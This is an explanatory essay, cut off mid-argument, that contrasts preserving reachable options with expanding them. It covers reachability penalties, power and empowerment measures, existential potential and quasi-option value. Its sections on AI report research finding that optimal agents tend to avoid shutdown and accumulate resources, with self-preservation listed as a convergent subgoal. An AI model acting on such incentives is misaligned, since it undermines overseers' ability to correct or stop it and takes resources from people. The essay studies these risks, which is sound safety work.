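# Preserving reachable options versus expanding the set of options

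## Two principles about options

Keeping options open is a common rule of prudence for people who must act before they know what will matter. Economists and decision theorists have studied versions of it for decades, and more recently AI safety researchers have tried to write it into the objectives of artificial agents. The rule can mean avoiding the loss of options that are within reach now, or bringing as many options as possible within reach. A landowner might preserve options by declining to fell an orchard, or expand them by buying up the neighbourhood in case it proves useful, and would probably describe either choice as keeping options open.

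### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions. A *state* is a full description of the situation at a given moment. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, and it leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy* specifies an action for every state the agent might meet. An *option*, as used here, is an outcome that someone could still bring about from their current state.

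*Reachability* measures how surely, or how quickly, the best available policy would bring about an outcome from a given state. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines both versions. In the first, reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting to the outcome. In the second, each step of delay lowers reachability, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, an outcome that is certain to arrive after $N$ steps has reachability $\gamma^N$. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the difference on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, with the example of a broken vase that somebody could repair. The first version counts no loss because the intact vase is still reachable, while the second counts a loss because repair takes time. Neither version depends on what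 the agent will actually do, so an owner who will never build a school still has the school as an option if some policy would produce one.

A *baseline* is the state of affairs against which one measures gains and losses of options. Without a baseline, "losing an option" has no definite meaning.

For example, a site might have three possible later uses: A (housing), B (a school) and C (an orchard, which is already there). A neighbouring plot is on sale today and would allow D (a clinic) and E (a workshop). The offer lapses if the owner does not take it. We assume that the price does not affect any of the five uses. The owner can choose among four actions.

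| Action | What the owner does | Uses still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | Nothing | A, B, C |
| DISCARD | Fells the orchard | A, B |
| SWAP | Gives up the orchard for the plot | A, B, D, E |
| ADD | Buys part of the plot | A, B, C, D |

The uses are alternatives. If A, B and C are open, the owner could still choose any one of them, but all three might not fit on the land together.

This morning, before anyone has acted, the owner can still reach each of the five uses, including the clinic and the workshop. If the owner does nothing, the offer lapses and closes off those two. Waiting therefore counts as a loss only if the owner measures from this morning rather than from what inaction leaves. Unless otherwise stated, the baseline for the site is A, B and C, the uses that WAIT leaves open.

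### The principles stated

The *preservation principle* is: do not make any option less reachable than it is in the baseline. Write $R(s,o)$ for the reachability of option $o$ from state $s$, and $b$ for the baseline state. An action that leads to $s$ complies when

$$R(s,o) \ge R(b,o) \quad \text{for every option } o.$$

The *expansion principle* is to make as many options as reachable as possible. In its simplest form, this means picking the action that leads to the state with the largest total $\sum_o R(s,o)$.

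The words "for every" in the first formula mean that the preservation principle applies to each option separately, so no number of clinics and workshops makes up for a lost orchard. A total allows that trade, which is why SWAP is the awkward case, though how awkward depends on how one counts. WAIT satisfies the preservation principle completely and leaves the owner nothing further to do, whereas under the expansion principle there is more to do as long as anything more could come within reach. ADD complies with both principles because the preservation principle permits gains, though it gives no reason to seek them.

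The preservation principle would be unworkable as an absolute prohibition, because even making an omelette removes the option of having whole eggs. Krakovna and colleagues use this example to argue for penalizing the loss of options instead of banning it. The agent's objective is the reward for its task minus the penalty, which should outweigh the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase but not the reward for making the omelette. The penalty is zero whenever every option is at least as reachable as in the baseline, and the agent gets no bonus for exceeding the baseline. This *loss-only penalty* is the closest formal counterpart to the preservation principle.

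### Why people with incomplete values reach for this rule

An owner who knew that a school was worth more than an orchard, and an orchard more than housing, would have little use for either principle. Keeping options open appeals to people who cannot yet rank the outcomes. Some of them are waiting for facts. Others have *incomplete values*, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, the owner may prefer neither the school nor the orchard, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the orchard would make it the better choice, but with incomplete values, an orchard with a new bench is still not clearly better than the school.

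*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) names Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among the theorists who deny that rationality requires a complete ranking. It says a comparison may fail because the objects are obscure, the computation is too demanding, or nobody has listed all the alternatives.

An agent who cannot rank the options cannot "choose the best" and needs another rule. Truman Bewley's rule was inertia. As *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) summarises it, the agent has a default and leaves it for an alternative if and only if they prefer that alternative. An owner whose default is WAIT, and who cannot rank keeping the orchard against gaining a clinic and a workshop, therefore turns SWAP down.

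But inertia protects the default, whatever it is. If a felling contract were already running, someone guided by inertia would let the orchard be cut down. To move from inertia to keeping options open, one must also believe that the gaps in one's values may close later and that the choice should still be available when they do.

There is some evidence on both halves of this. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) models a fully attentive person, such as a patient with a life-threatening disease, who has some chance of putting off an unforced choice whenever the menu holds more than one desirable item. In an experiment with lotteries, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that subjects failed to decide more often when facing hard two-item menus than when facing larger ones. This suggests that incomparability stopped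 them more than the number of options did. During the experiment, the share of subjects with at least one intransitive pattern (A over B, B over C, yet not A over C) fell from 25% to 12%, and those who learned to maximise seemed to be discovering or constructing their preferences along the way. So people can fill gaps in their values, but these subjects did so by choosing repeatedly, which nobody can do with an orchard.

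### Why the difference matters for AI systems

The gap between the two principles is mostly a matter of money for a private owner, but for a capable AI system it affects who ends up in control. Designers cannot write down everything people value, and a general instruction not to close off options looks like an easy partial substitute. Krakovna, speaking to AXRP, described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". The preservation principle would provide this through restraint. The expansion principle would instead encourage the system to seek resources, influence over others and freedom from interruption, because these make many outcomes reachable at once.

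Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this a mathematical form. They define *attainable value* as the most an agent could achieve for a given goal from a given state, and *power* as, roughly, attainable value averaged over many possible goals. They then prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. For example, a robot in a room with a vase tends not to break it, since breaking it strictly reduces what the robot can do later. A safety designer would want this behaviour, but for much the same reason, an agent that people can switch off tends to avoid being switched off, which the designer fears. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment.

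In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) lists optionality, resource acquisition and self-preservation among the subgoals that capable agents converge on, but concedes that the argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences.

How much danger follows is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals and that agents will pursue it from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money helps with most people's goals, but most people do not rob banks, because they care about other things too. This seems a fair objection to predictions about agents with arbitrary goals, but it is weaker for an agent whose designers have made the expansion principle its objective. Such an agent would pursue options by design, though it is unclear how far it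 would go and what else in its objective would hold it back.

### Where the question arose

The early formal rules concerned robots that could break. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) studied how a robot can explore unfamiliar surroundings by trial and error. Most exploration algorithms assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the robot can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that cannot fly again after a crash. Their rule allows only exploration policies that would let the robot, whenever someone recalls it, return to its home state with at least a preset probability.

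Reversibility of this kind largely preserves an agent's options, because an agent that can return to its starting state can also reach whatever was reachable from there, though with a delay. But Krakovna and colleagues found two faults in it. First, once one broken vase has made return impossible, breaking a hundred more adds no further penalty. Second, it can lead to *interference*, in which the agent stops events it did not cause only because they would remove options. If a person is about to eat some food, for example, eating it would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Their own measure, relative reachability, adds up the shortfall in each option compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing. The person would eat the food in that baseline too, so the measure gives the agent no reason to take it away.

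*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the 2018 work back to a 2016 survey of AI safety problems by Amodei and colleagues, and through a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with one in which the agent was never deployed. After 2018, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli asked how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals instead of which states it could still reach. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls the aim "conservative agency", which means pursuing the main objective while staying able to pursue others. It also contains a proposition headed "Keeping options open tends to be Power-seeking and tends to be optimal".

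The expansion principle has a separate origin but uses the same slogan. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) looked for a drive that could guide an organism with no specific task. They proposed *empowerment*, the maximum amount of information an agent could send through the environment from its actuators to its own sensors. This definition doesn't include a baseline. Their motivating examples were a bacterium seeking sugar, a chimpanzee seeking rank and a person seeking money, all of which they interpreted as a drive towards states "with more potential for control or influence".

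Both lines of research are still active. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents by what it would take to undo their effects, from actions that change nothing to actions with no practical means of compensation. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) apply expansion to people. Their AI system would try to increase human power, with extra weight on those who have least. They object that the reachability measures count what an action forecloses from the agent's point of view.

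### What it would take for the preservation principle to be stable

The two principles are different in theory but may not stay different in practice. Someone who adopts the preservation principle could find, after thinking through the reason for it or living by it for a few years, that it has led to the same acquisitions the expansion principle would have recommended. The preservation principle is *stable* if it passes three tests.

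1. *The reason for the rule stops at the baseline.* Whatever justifies keeping the orchard must not justify buying land for a clinic equally well. "It may turn out that we need it" appears to cover both. "People already depend on it" might cover only the orchard.
2. *An agent optimising for the rule gains nothing by acquiring more.* A rule can give no credit at all for the clinic and the workshop and still reward an agent for buying the plot, if the orchard's water happens to run across it.
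3. *Reapplying the rule over time does not change what it asks.* Suppose the owner takes ADD on Monday and on Tuesday starts measuring losses from Tuesday's holdings. The clinic, which nobody was obliged to acquire, is now something the owner may not give up.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the owner keeps the orchard because of a promise to the people who use it. The promise gives no reason to add options beyond the baseline, but an agent devoted to keeping it might still buy half the valley to make sure nothing ever threatens the trees. Stability also does not require refusing gains. The owner may have excellent reasons to choose ADD, such as a shortage of doctors, as long as they do not come from the preservation principle itself.

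## How options are counted, and when they can grow

Felling the orchard removes an option under any sensible way of counting. Whether SWAP causes a net loss, and whether buying land can add an option, depends on what one measures and from which state.

### Reachability and losses

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which revises their earlier paper, write the reachability of an outcome $o$ from a state $s$ as

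$$R(s,o)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(s,o)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $N_\pi(s,o)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $o$ under that policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. If $o$ is never reached, $N$ is infinite and the term is zero. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the version with no penalty for delay.

The same quantity can be worked out one step at a time:

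$$R(s,o)=\gamma\,\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s',o)\quad\text{for } s\neq o,\qquad R(o,o)=1,$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In words, the agent takes the action that leaves the outcome most reachable on average, and the step costs a factor of $\gamma$.

*Relative reachability* is the average shortfall against the baseline state $b$:

$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\max\big(R(b,o)-R(s,o),\,0\big).$$

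$O$ is the set of $|O|$ outcomes. Taking the maximum with zero ignores any gain, so this is a loss-only penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Someone who breaks the first vase can no longer reach "both intact" or "only the second broken", so without discounting the penalty is 2/4. With discounting it is $(1+\gamma)/4$, which is slightly less, because "only the second broken" was one step away before the break and counted for $\gamma$ instead of 1.

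Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize changes in attainable value instead:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could achieve for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty uses the absolute value of each difference from inaction, so it counts both gains and losses in what the agent could achieve. It is divided by the total attainable value under inaction because the units of each goal are arbitrary. The penalty reduces to relative reachability if each goal gives a reward of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for any other, and if only decreases count, with some qualifications about outcomes the agent can visit twice.

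Measuring options by goals rather than by reachability makes a practical difference because one outcome can partly substitute for another. Suppose a goal assigns a value of 1 to an orchard, 0.9 to a clinic and 0 to the other uses. SWAP lowers the goal's attainable value by only 0.1, but it lowers the orchard's reachability from 1 to 0.

### The site, measured several ways

For the site, reachability is not discounted, so each of the five uses scores 1 if it is still open and 0 if it is not. The baseline is the set of uses still open after WAIT.

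| Measure | WAIT | DISCARD | SWAP | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses still open | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| Loss-only penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two-way penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share of the five uses reachable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss of the total only | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Power | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1.58 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

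SWAP loses one of the five uses, the orchard, so its loss-only penalty is 0.2. Its two-way penalty is 0.6, because that penalty also counts the two uses SWAP gains, the clinic and the workshop. ADD gains the clinic and loses nothing, so its loss-only penalty is 0 and its two-way penalty is 0.2.

"Loss of the total only" may look like a harmless simplification of the loss-only penalty. It compares the share of uses still open with the baseline share of 0.6 and charges for any fall. But SWAP raises the share to 0.8, so the orchard goes for free. The two penalties differ only in the order of two operations:

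$$\sum_o\max\big(R(b,o)-R(s,o),0\big)\qquad\text{against}\qquad\max\Big(\sum_o\big[R(b,o)-R(s,o)\big],0\Big).$$

The left-hand side discards the gains for each option and then adds up what remains. The right-hand side adds first, so the gains for the clinic and the workshop offset the loss for the orchard. Under the right-hand version, an agent could give up all three original uses without penalty if it found three new ones. The preservation principle therefore requires discarding the gains before adding.

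### Power and empowerment

Turner and colleagues, in their paper on optimal policies, define power as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[V^*_r(s)-r(s)\big].$$

The average runs over reward functions $r$, each representing a possible goal. $V^*_r(s)$ is the attainable value for that goal from $s$. Subtracting $r(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

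The table uses a simple case in which each use has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the owner must choose a use in the next step and then keep it. The power of a state with $k$ uses open is the average value of the highest of $k$ draws, which is $k/(k+1)$. The third use therefore adds 0.083, and the fourth adds only 0.05. A different distribution of goals would give different figures. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has maximal power if every goal in the distribution is to be in it.

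Empowerment over $n$ steps is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p}\ I(A;S_n),$$

where $A$ is the agent's sequence of actions, $S_n$ is what it observes after $n$ steps, and $p$ is the probability with which it picks each sequence. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much an observer would learn about the actions from seeing the result. In a world without chance, each distinct result the agent can produce works like one symbol in an alphabet, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results.

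That number stays the same when one option replaces another. If the owner gave up the orchard and got only the clinic in return, three uses would be open before and after, so empowerment would be 1.58 bits both times, but the loss-only penalty would be 0.2. Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty on falls in empowerment and found that an agent could replace one object on a conveyor belt with a different one without incurring a penalty. In their two-vase example, breaking either vase leaves two reachable states, but relative reachability puts the two situations 1/4 apart because the states are different.

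Power has the same limitation when the goals are symmetric across outcomes, since $k/(k+1)$ depends only on the number of reachable outcomes, $k$. Averaging over goals before comparing with the baseline also nets gains against losses. Comparing attainable value goal by goal reveals the loss of the orchard under the goals that favor having one.

Turner and colleagues object in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment is too sensitive to how one encodes the agent's actions. The paper on optimal policies adds that the horizon $n$ is arbitrary, and describes a state whose empowerment never settles on a long-run value because it depends on whether $n$ is odd or even.

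### Ranking sets of options without weights

Treating the five uses as equal is itself a value judgement. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some outcomes far more than others. With weights, SWAP raises the total if the clinic and the workshop together outweigh the orchard. But an owner with incomplete values may not have these weights.

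*Inclusion* ranks sets of options without weights. One set ranks at least as high as another if it contains everything in the other. ADD ranks above WAIT, and WAIT above DISCARD. SWAP also ranks above DISCARD, but inclusion cannot rank it against WAIT or ADD, because in each pair, each set has an option the other lacks. Without chance or discounting, inclusion is the same as the preservation principle, under which an action complies if the set it leaves includes the baseline set. Inclusion does not determine whether trading an orchard for a clinic is an improvement, which seems right for someone whose values do not determine it either.

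Counting gives a complete ranking, and there is a well-known argument that nothing else will do. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three conditions leave counting as the only way to rank finite sets of options by the freedom they offer:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
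3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank.

At the site, the orchard alone and the clinic alone offer equal freedom, so {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} remain equal when housing and a school are added to both. The clinic with the workshop offers more freedom than the clinic alone, so with the same additions, {A, B, D, E} ranks above {A, B, D}, and therefore above {A, B, C}. Together, these conditions rank SWAP above WAIT without any information about the orchard's value.

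The third condition is probably the weak point. Housing alone and a clinic alone rank equal. If we add to each set another clinic, identical to the first except for its blue door, the condition requires the two sets to remain equal. But a choice between housing and a clinic is surely more of a choice than one between two clinics that differ only in their doors.

Counting also depends on how finely options are divided. Suppose the orchard could grow apples, pears or cherries, and somebody lists these as three uses instead of one. WAIT now leaves five uses open and SWAP four, so the ranking flips even though the land hasn't changed. The loss-only penalty for SWAP rises from 1/5 to 3/7. Inclusion gives the same verdict as before, because SWAP loses all three kinds of orchard together.

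Inclusion also has this problem, because a finer description can expose losses that a coarser one hides. If ADD requires removing an old hedge, it keeps "an orchard" open but closes "an orchard with the old hedge". If the description specifies the position of every leaf, every action closes something, so the preservation principle forbids everything except the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues offer a partial remedy for large state spaces, where an agent may be unable to reach an exact state but able to reach a similar one. They count a state at distance $\delta$ from the target as $e^{-\delta}$, so a near match at distance 0.1 counts for 0.90 and a poor one at distance 1 counts for 0.37. Someone still has to choose how to measure distance, which requires judging whether hedges matter.

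### Why the reachable set can only shrink

Without discounting, no action can create an option, although ADD has so far appeared to. If the owner can reach the clinic by following some policy after taking an action, then the owner could already reach it before, by taking that action and then following the policy. The set of reachable outcomes can therefore lose members over time, but it can't gain any.

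Chance alters this only slightly. With $\gamma=1$, the one-step formula implies that for every action $a$,

$$R(s,o)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s',o).$$

The left side is the outcome's reachability now, and the right side is its average reachability after the action. The inequality holds because $R(s,o)$ already assumes the best action. A particular outcome can still become more reachable through luck. If the clinic needs planning permission and the application has an even chance of approval, the clinic's reachability is 0.5 before the decision and either 1 after an approval or 0 after a refusal, which still averages 0.5.

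Now measure losses from this morning, when all five uses were open. WAIT lets the clinic and the workshop lapse and loses 0.4. DISCARD loses 0.6. SWAP loses only the orchard and ADD only the workshop, so each loses 0.2. These figures are 1 minus the share reachable in the table. There are no gains for the penalty to discard, because nothing can exceed its starting reachability, and so

$$\text{average loss from the start}=\text{average reachability at the start}-\text{average reachability now}.$$

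The first term on the right is fixed, so minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the total, and the two principles coincide. An owner who wanted only to keep the options open this morning would buy land, and would be indifferent between SWAP and ADD. This follows from taking the present as the baseline and counting as "reachable" everything that a perfect policy could bring about, whether or not the owner is greedy.

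When chance is involved, the equation holds for averages taken before the outcome is known, but a penalty on the state that actually results behaves a little differently. In the planning case, this penalty is 0 after an approval and 0.5 after a refusal. It averages 0.25 even though average reachability has not changed, which gives the owner a reason never to send the application. This makes the penalty differ from the expansion principle, but in a way that hardly anyone would want.

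### How the two principles come apart

Measuring from the inaction baseline separates a loss-only penalty from the expansion principle most clearly. The shrinking law holds along a single course of events and does not compare one course with another. WAIT and ADD both start from the five uses available this morning, but WAIT loses two of them and ADD loses one. Measured against inaction, ADD therefore shows a gain of 0.2, although it has only lost fewer uses than WAIT. The expansion principle gives credit for that gain, and a loss-only penalty does not. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, which brings difficulties of its own.

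The two principles also differ under discounting, because an outcome's reachability rises as the agent gets closer to it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value Krakovna and colleagues used for their discounted measures, an outcome ten steps away has reachability $0.99^{10}=0.904$. After the agent takes five steps straight towards the outcome, this rises to $0.99^5=0.951$. The loss-only penalty gives no bonus for the rise, but the total increases.

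By the one-step formula, a single action can raise the average reachability of an outcome by a factor of at most $1/\gamma$, or about 1% here. Suppose a crane takes one step to buy and cuts the time needed to build a school from ten steps to five. Before the purchase, the school is already six steps away, because the best policy includes buying the crane. Its reachability is therefore 0.941, not the 0.904 of a ten-step build, and the purchase raises it by only 0.01, to 0.951. The crane is attractive under the expansion principle because it also brings housing, the clinic and the workshop one step closer, whereas a step towards one building is often a step away from the others.

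Turner and colleagues prove that if two states lead to each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most $1-\gamma$. A far-sighted agent can therefore gain very little power from a single move that it could immediately undo. When $\gamma=1$, the shrinking law also applies to power. The site starts the morning with a power of 5/6, or about 0.83, and each of the four actions lowers it.

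The third way for options to grow is the one most people have in mind. Reachability assumes the agent follows the best possible policy, even if nobody could find it. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has a reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They propose using the best policy the agent knows instead. In their example, an agent can go left to reach one of two final states or right to reach one of three, but two of the three on the right can each be reached only by taking one specific action out of $10^{10^{10}}$.

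Rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing acts at random and has a power of 1/2. Once it has found the three easy states, its power is 3/4, and an agent that could solve the whole environment would have 5/6. The environment stays the same, and only the agent's knowledge grows. An agent that knows only the three easy states has more power on the left, where two of them are, although a perfect agent would have more on the right.

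One can also count only what the owner could do with the money and tools now in hand. A loan then adds options, because the count leaves out every policy that begins with getting a loan. Counting only what is achievable within a fixed number of steps has the same effect, since outcomes beyond the horizon come into range as the agent moves. On any of these narrower counts the reachable set can grow, so the expansion principle gives a reason to learn, save, borrow and build that the preservation principle does not. Counting this way seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by having options, but it makes the list of options depend on what one includes in present means.

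### Humanity's potential

The shrinking law appears in the literature on existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a 2019 talk in London, he described a permanent collapse of civilisation as one in which the futures now open to humanity shrink to a narrow range. Maheshwari, reviewing the book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, takes Ord to define potential as the set of all possible futures that remain open. If so, choices can close possibilities but cannot open them. A future that depends on some later invention was possible all along, so the invention adds nothing to humanity's potential, just as buying the plot adds nothing to what was reachable this morning.

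The definition does not settle how to measure potential. The group Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as making "a deliberate choice" not to define how the set of futures determines it. Maheshwari gives one reason why the set alone is not an adequate measure. It includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering, and it would be odd to count their loss among the things that make extinction bad. Restricting the set to good futures again requires values. Relative reachability over all states likewise penalizes an agent for making a disaster impossible, unless somebody has given disasters a weight of zero.

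Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines a measure that Ord mentions in a note, the value of the best future that remains possible. This measure cannot rise, since a future that was impossible earlier presumably cannot become possible later. It might fall, as when someone stays home from a party and never meets the person they would have spent their life with. Greaves objects first that, in practice, perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, because a quantum fluctuation could restore even an extinct humanity. In that case the measure never falls either. Her second objection is that if a global dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future is still possible, but most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

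Graded reachability seems to handle the fluctuation, whose probability is close to zero. It also seems to handle the takeover if 1% is the highest chance of the good future that any policy could achieve, because reachability is then 0.01 and nearly all of it has been lost. Suppose instead that people could certainly end the dictatorship if they all acted together, but almost certainly won't. Reachability is then 1, so by this measure the takeover has caused no loss. Greaves makes the corresponding objection to another measure from Ord's note, the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. The scenarios people fear are often those in which humanity is not expected to follow that course.

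Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value. Expected value depends on what people are likely to do as well as on what they could do, so the shrinking law no longer applies and potential can increase. This makes possible what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

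## Whether the reasons for keeping options also favour adding them

Someone who wants to preserve potential, or keep an orchard, usually has a reason, and that reason may also favour creating new potential or planting new orchards. The best-developed reason comes from environmental economics, where it began as a correction to cost-benefit analysis.

### Irreversible development

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs are still uncertain, such as developing wild land. They showed that in some important cases this uncertainty lowers the net benefit of the activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes should restrict development, because only preservation lets people act on what they later learn about the land.

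Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that could spare or destroy public forests. Planners often simplify such problems by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, again even for planners who are neutral about risk. The *irreversibility effect* is the additional reason to favour the reversible choice, which the shortcut leaves out.

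The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists three ingredients: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, there is no quasi-option value, however uncertain and permanent the consequences are.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose an owner can develop a piece of land now and earn 5 this period and 20 the next. If the owner preserves it, it yields nothing this period. Next period the owner can still develop it and earn 20, or keep it preserved, in which case it turns out to be worth either 36 or 0 with equal probability. We ignore discounting.

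| Course of action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Preserve for good | ½ × 36 + ½ × 0 = 18 |
| Preserve, then choose without news | the better of 20 and 18 = 20 |
| Preserve, then choose after the news | ½ × 36 + ½ × 20 = 28 |

An owner who follows the planners' shortcut treats the land as worth 18, sees that 25 is more than either 18 or 20, and develops. An owner who expects to learn the land's value before choosing should preserve it, because 28 is more than 25. Writing $X$ for the uncertain value of the land,

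$$\text{quasi-option value}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(20,X)\big]-\max\big(20,\mathbb{E}[X]\big)=28-20=8.$$

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) is the source of this definition, in which quasi-option value is the value of learning conditional on having preserved. Traeger separates it from a *simple option value*, the value of being able to develop later even if no news arrives, which here is 20 − 18 = 2. Developing now is worth 7 more than preserving permanently. Traeger's rule is to develop now only if this advantage exceeds the sum of the two option values. That sum is 10, so the owner should wait.

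The surplus of 3 is the *Dixit–Pindyck option value*, named after two economists who applied ideas from financial options to investment. It is the difference between the best the owner can do when free to invest now or wait for news (28) and the best the owner can do when the choice is now or never (25). The two measures are easy to confuse, and Traeger wrote the paper partly to prevent this.

In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although one sets a bound on the other. In the example, news is worth 8 to an owner who has already committed to waiting. An owner who is still free to develop can get 25 without any news, so the prospect of news improves that owner's position by only 3. Hanemann also warns that some of these results need changing when the owner can develop any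 fraction of the land instead of all or none.

### Preference for flexibility

In the ring-road and wilderness cases, the missing information is about the world. For people with incomplete values, it is at least partly about their own future preferences. The economist Tjalling Koopmans addressed this second kind of ignorance in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In the proceedings of a Vatican conference, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described the paper as an attempt to formalise a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. These future preferences might be between different goods at the same date, or between different timings of the same goods.

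Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. A person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. They may then consider a menu with both a school and an orchard strictly better than either alone. Someone who already knew which they would pick would not, because the other item would add nothing.

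Kreps needed one further condition. If adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, then adding the same items to a larger menu containing the first brings no benefit either. Anyone whose ranking of menus meets both conditions behaves as if they gave each menu $M$ the value

$$V(M)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in M}u(x,s),$$

where each $s$ is a possible future state of their tastes and $u(x,s)$ is how much they would like item $x$ in that state. The person doesn't have to know what the states are, because Kreps constructs them from the ranking. Nehring (1999) interprets them as a trace of contingencies that people expect without being able to foresee them in detail, and characterises the resulting attitude as a preference for "more opportunities in expectation".

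Kraus and Sagi model an agent with incomplete values, who cannot rank all future decisions but has to choose consistently over time. Together, these conditions give flexibility a value of its own. If the agent can rank every future decision, the theory reduces to the standard one. Their result seems to be the closest thing in economics to a proof that people with incomplete values should care about keeping options open.

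### Why the argument passes the baseline

Kreps's first condition compares a menu with its subsets, so it can support a complaint about losing items. It supports a wish for new ones equally well. For any state of tastes $s$ and any new item $y$,

$$\max_{x\in M\cup\{y\}}u(x,s)\;\ge\;\max_{x\in M}u(x,s).$$

A person who is free to ignore the new item cannot do worse for having it. This is true whatever the person's values turn out to be, which is why it appeals to people who don't know their values. The inequality also holds for any $M$, not only the set of options the person has now or would have had by doing nothing. The person therefore gains exactly as much from adding $y$ to $M$ as they would lose from removing $y$ from $M\cup\{y\}$.

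Diminishing returns do not justify the baseline. A fourth use adds less to the landowner's power than a third, which is a reason to care more about a loss than about an equal-sized gain. But the fourth use still adds something, and the preservation principle gives gains no weight at all.

The arithmetic of waiting extends in the same way. Suppose the owner from the example has preserved the first piece of land, and a neighbour offers a second with the same prospects for next period. The neighbour wants 20, which is what the land would be worth to a buyer who expected no news, plus a premium $p$. The offer expires today. With news on the way the land is worth 28, so buying it yields

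$$28-(20+p)=8-p,$$

and the owner should pay any premium up to 8. This is the same 8 that counted in favour of preserving the first piece. Someone who accepts quasi-option value as a reason to keep land has to accept it as a reason to buy land, at least on these terms. Formal models of artificial agents that are unsure of their goals take the same step.

### Declining is usually reversible

The best reply begins by asking why the offer has to expire today. Usually it doesn't. If the second piece will still be on sale next period at the same price, the owner can wait for the news and buy only if the land turns out to be worth 36. Waiting then yields

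$$\tfrac12\big(36-20-p\big)=8-\tfrac{p}{2},$$

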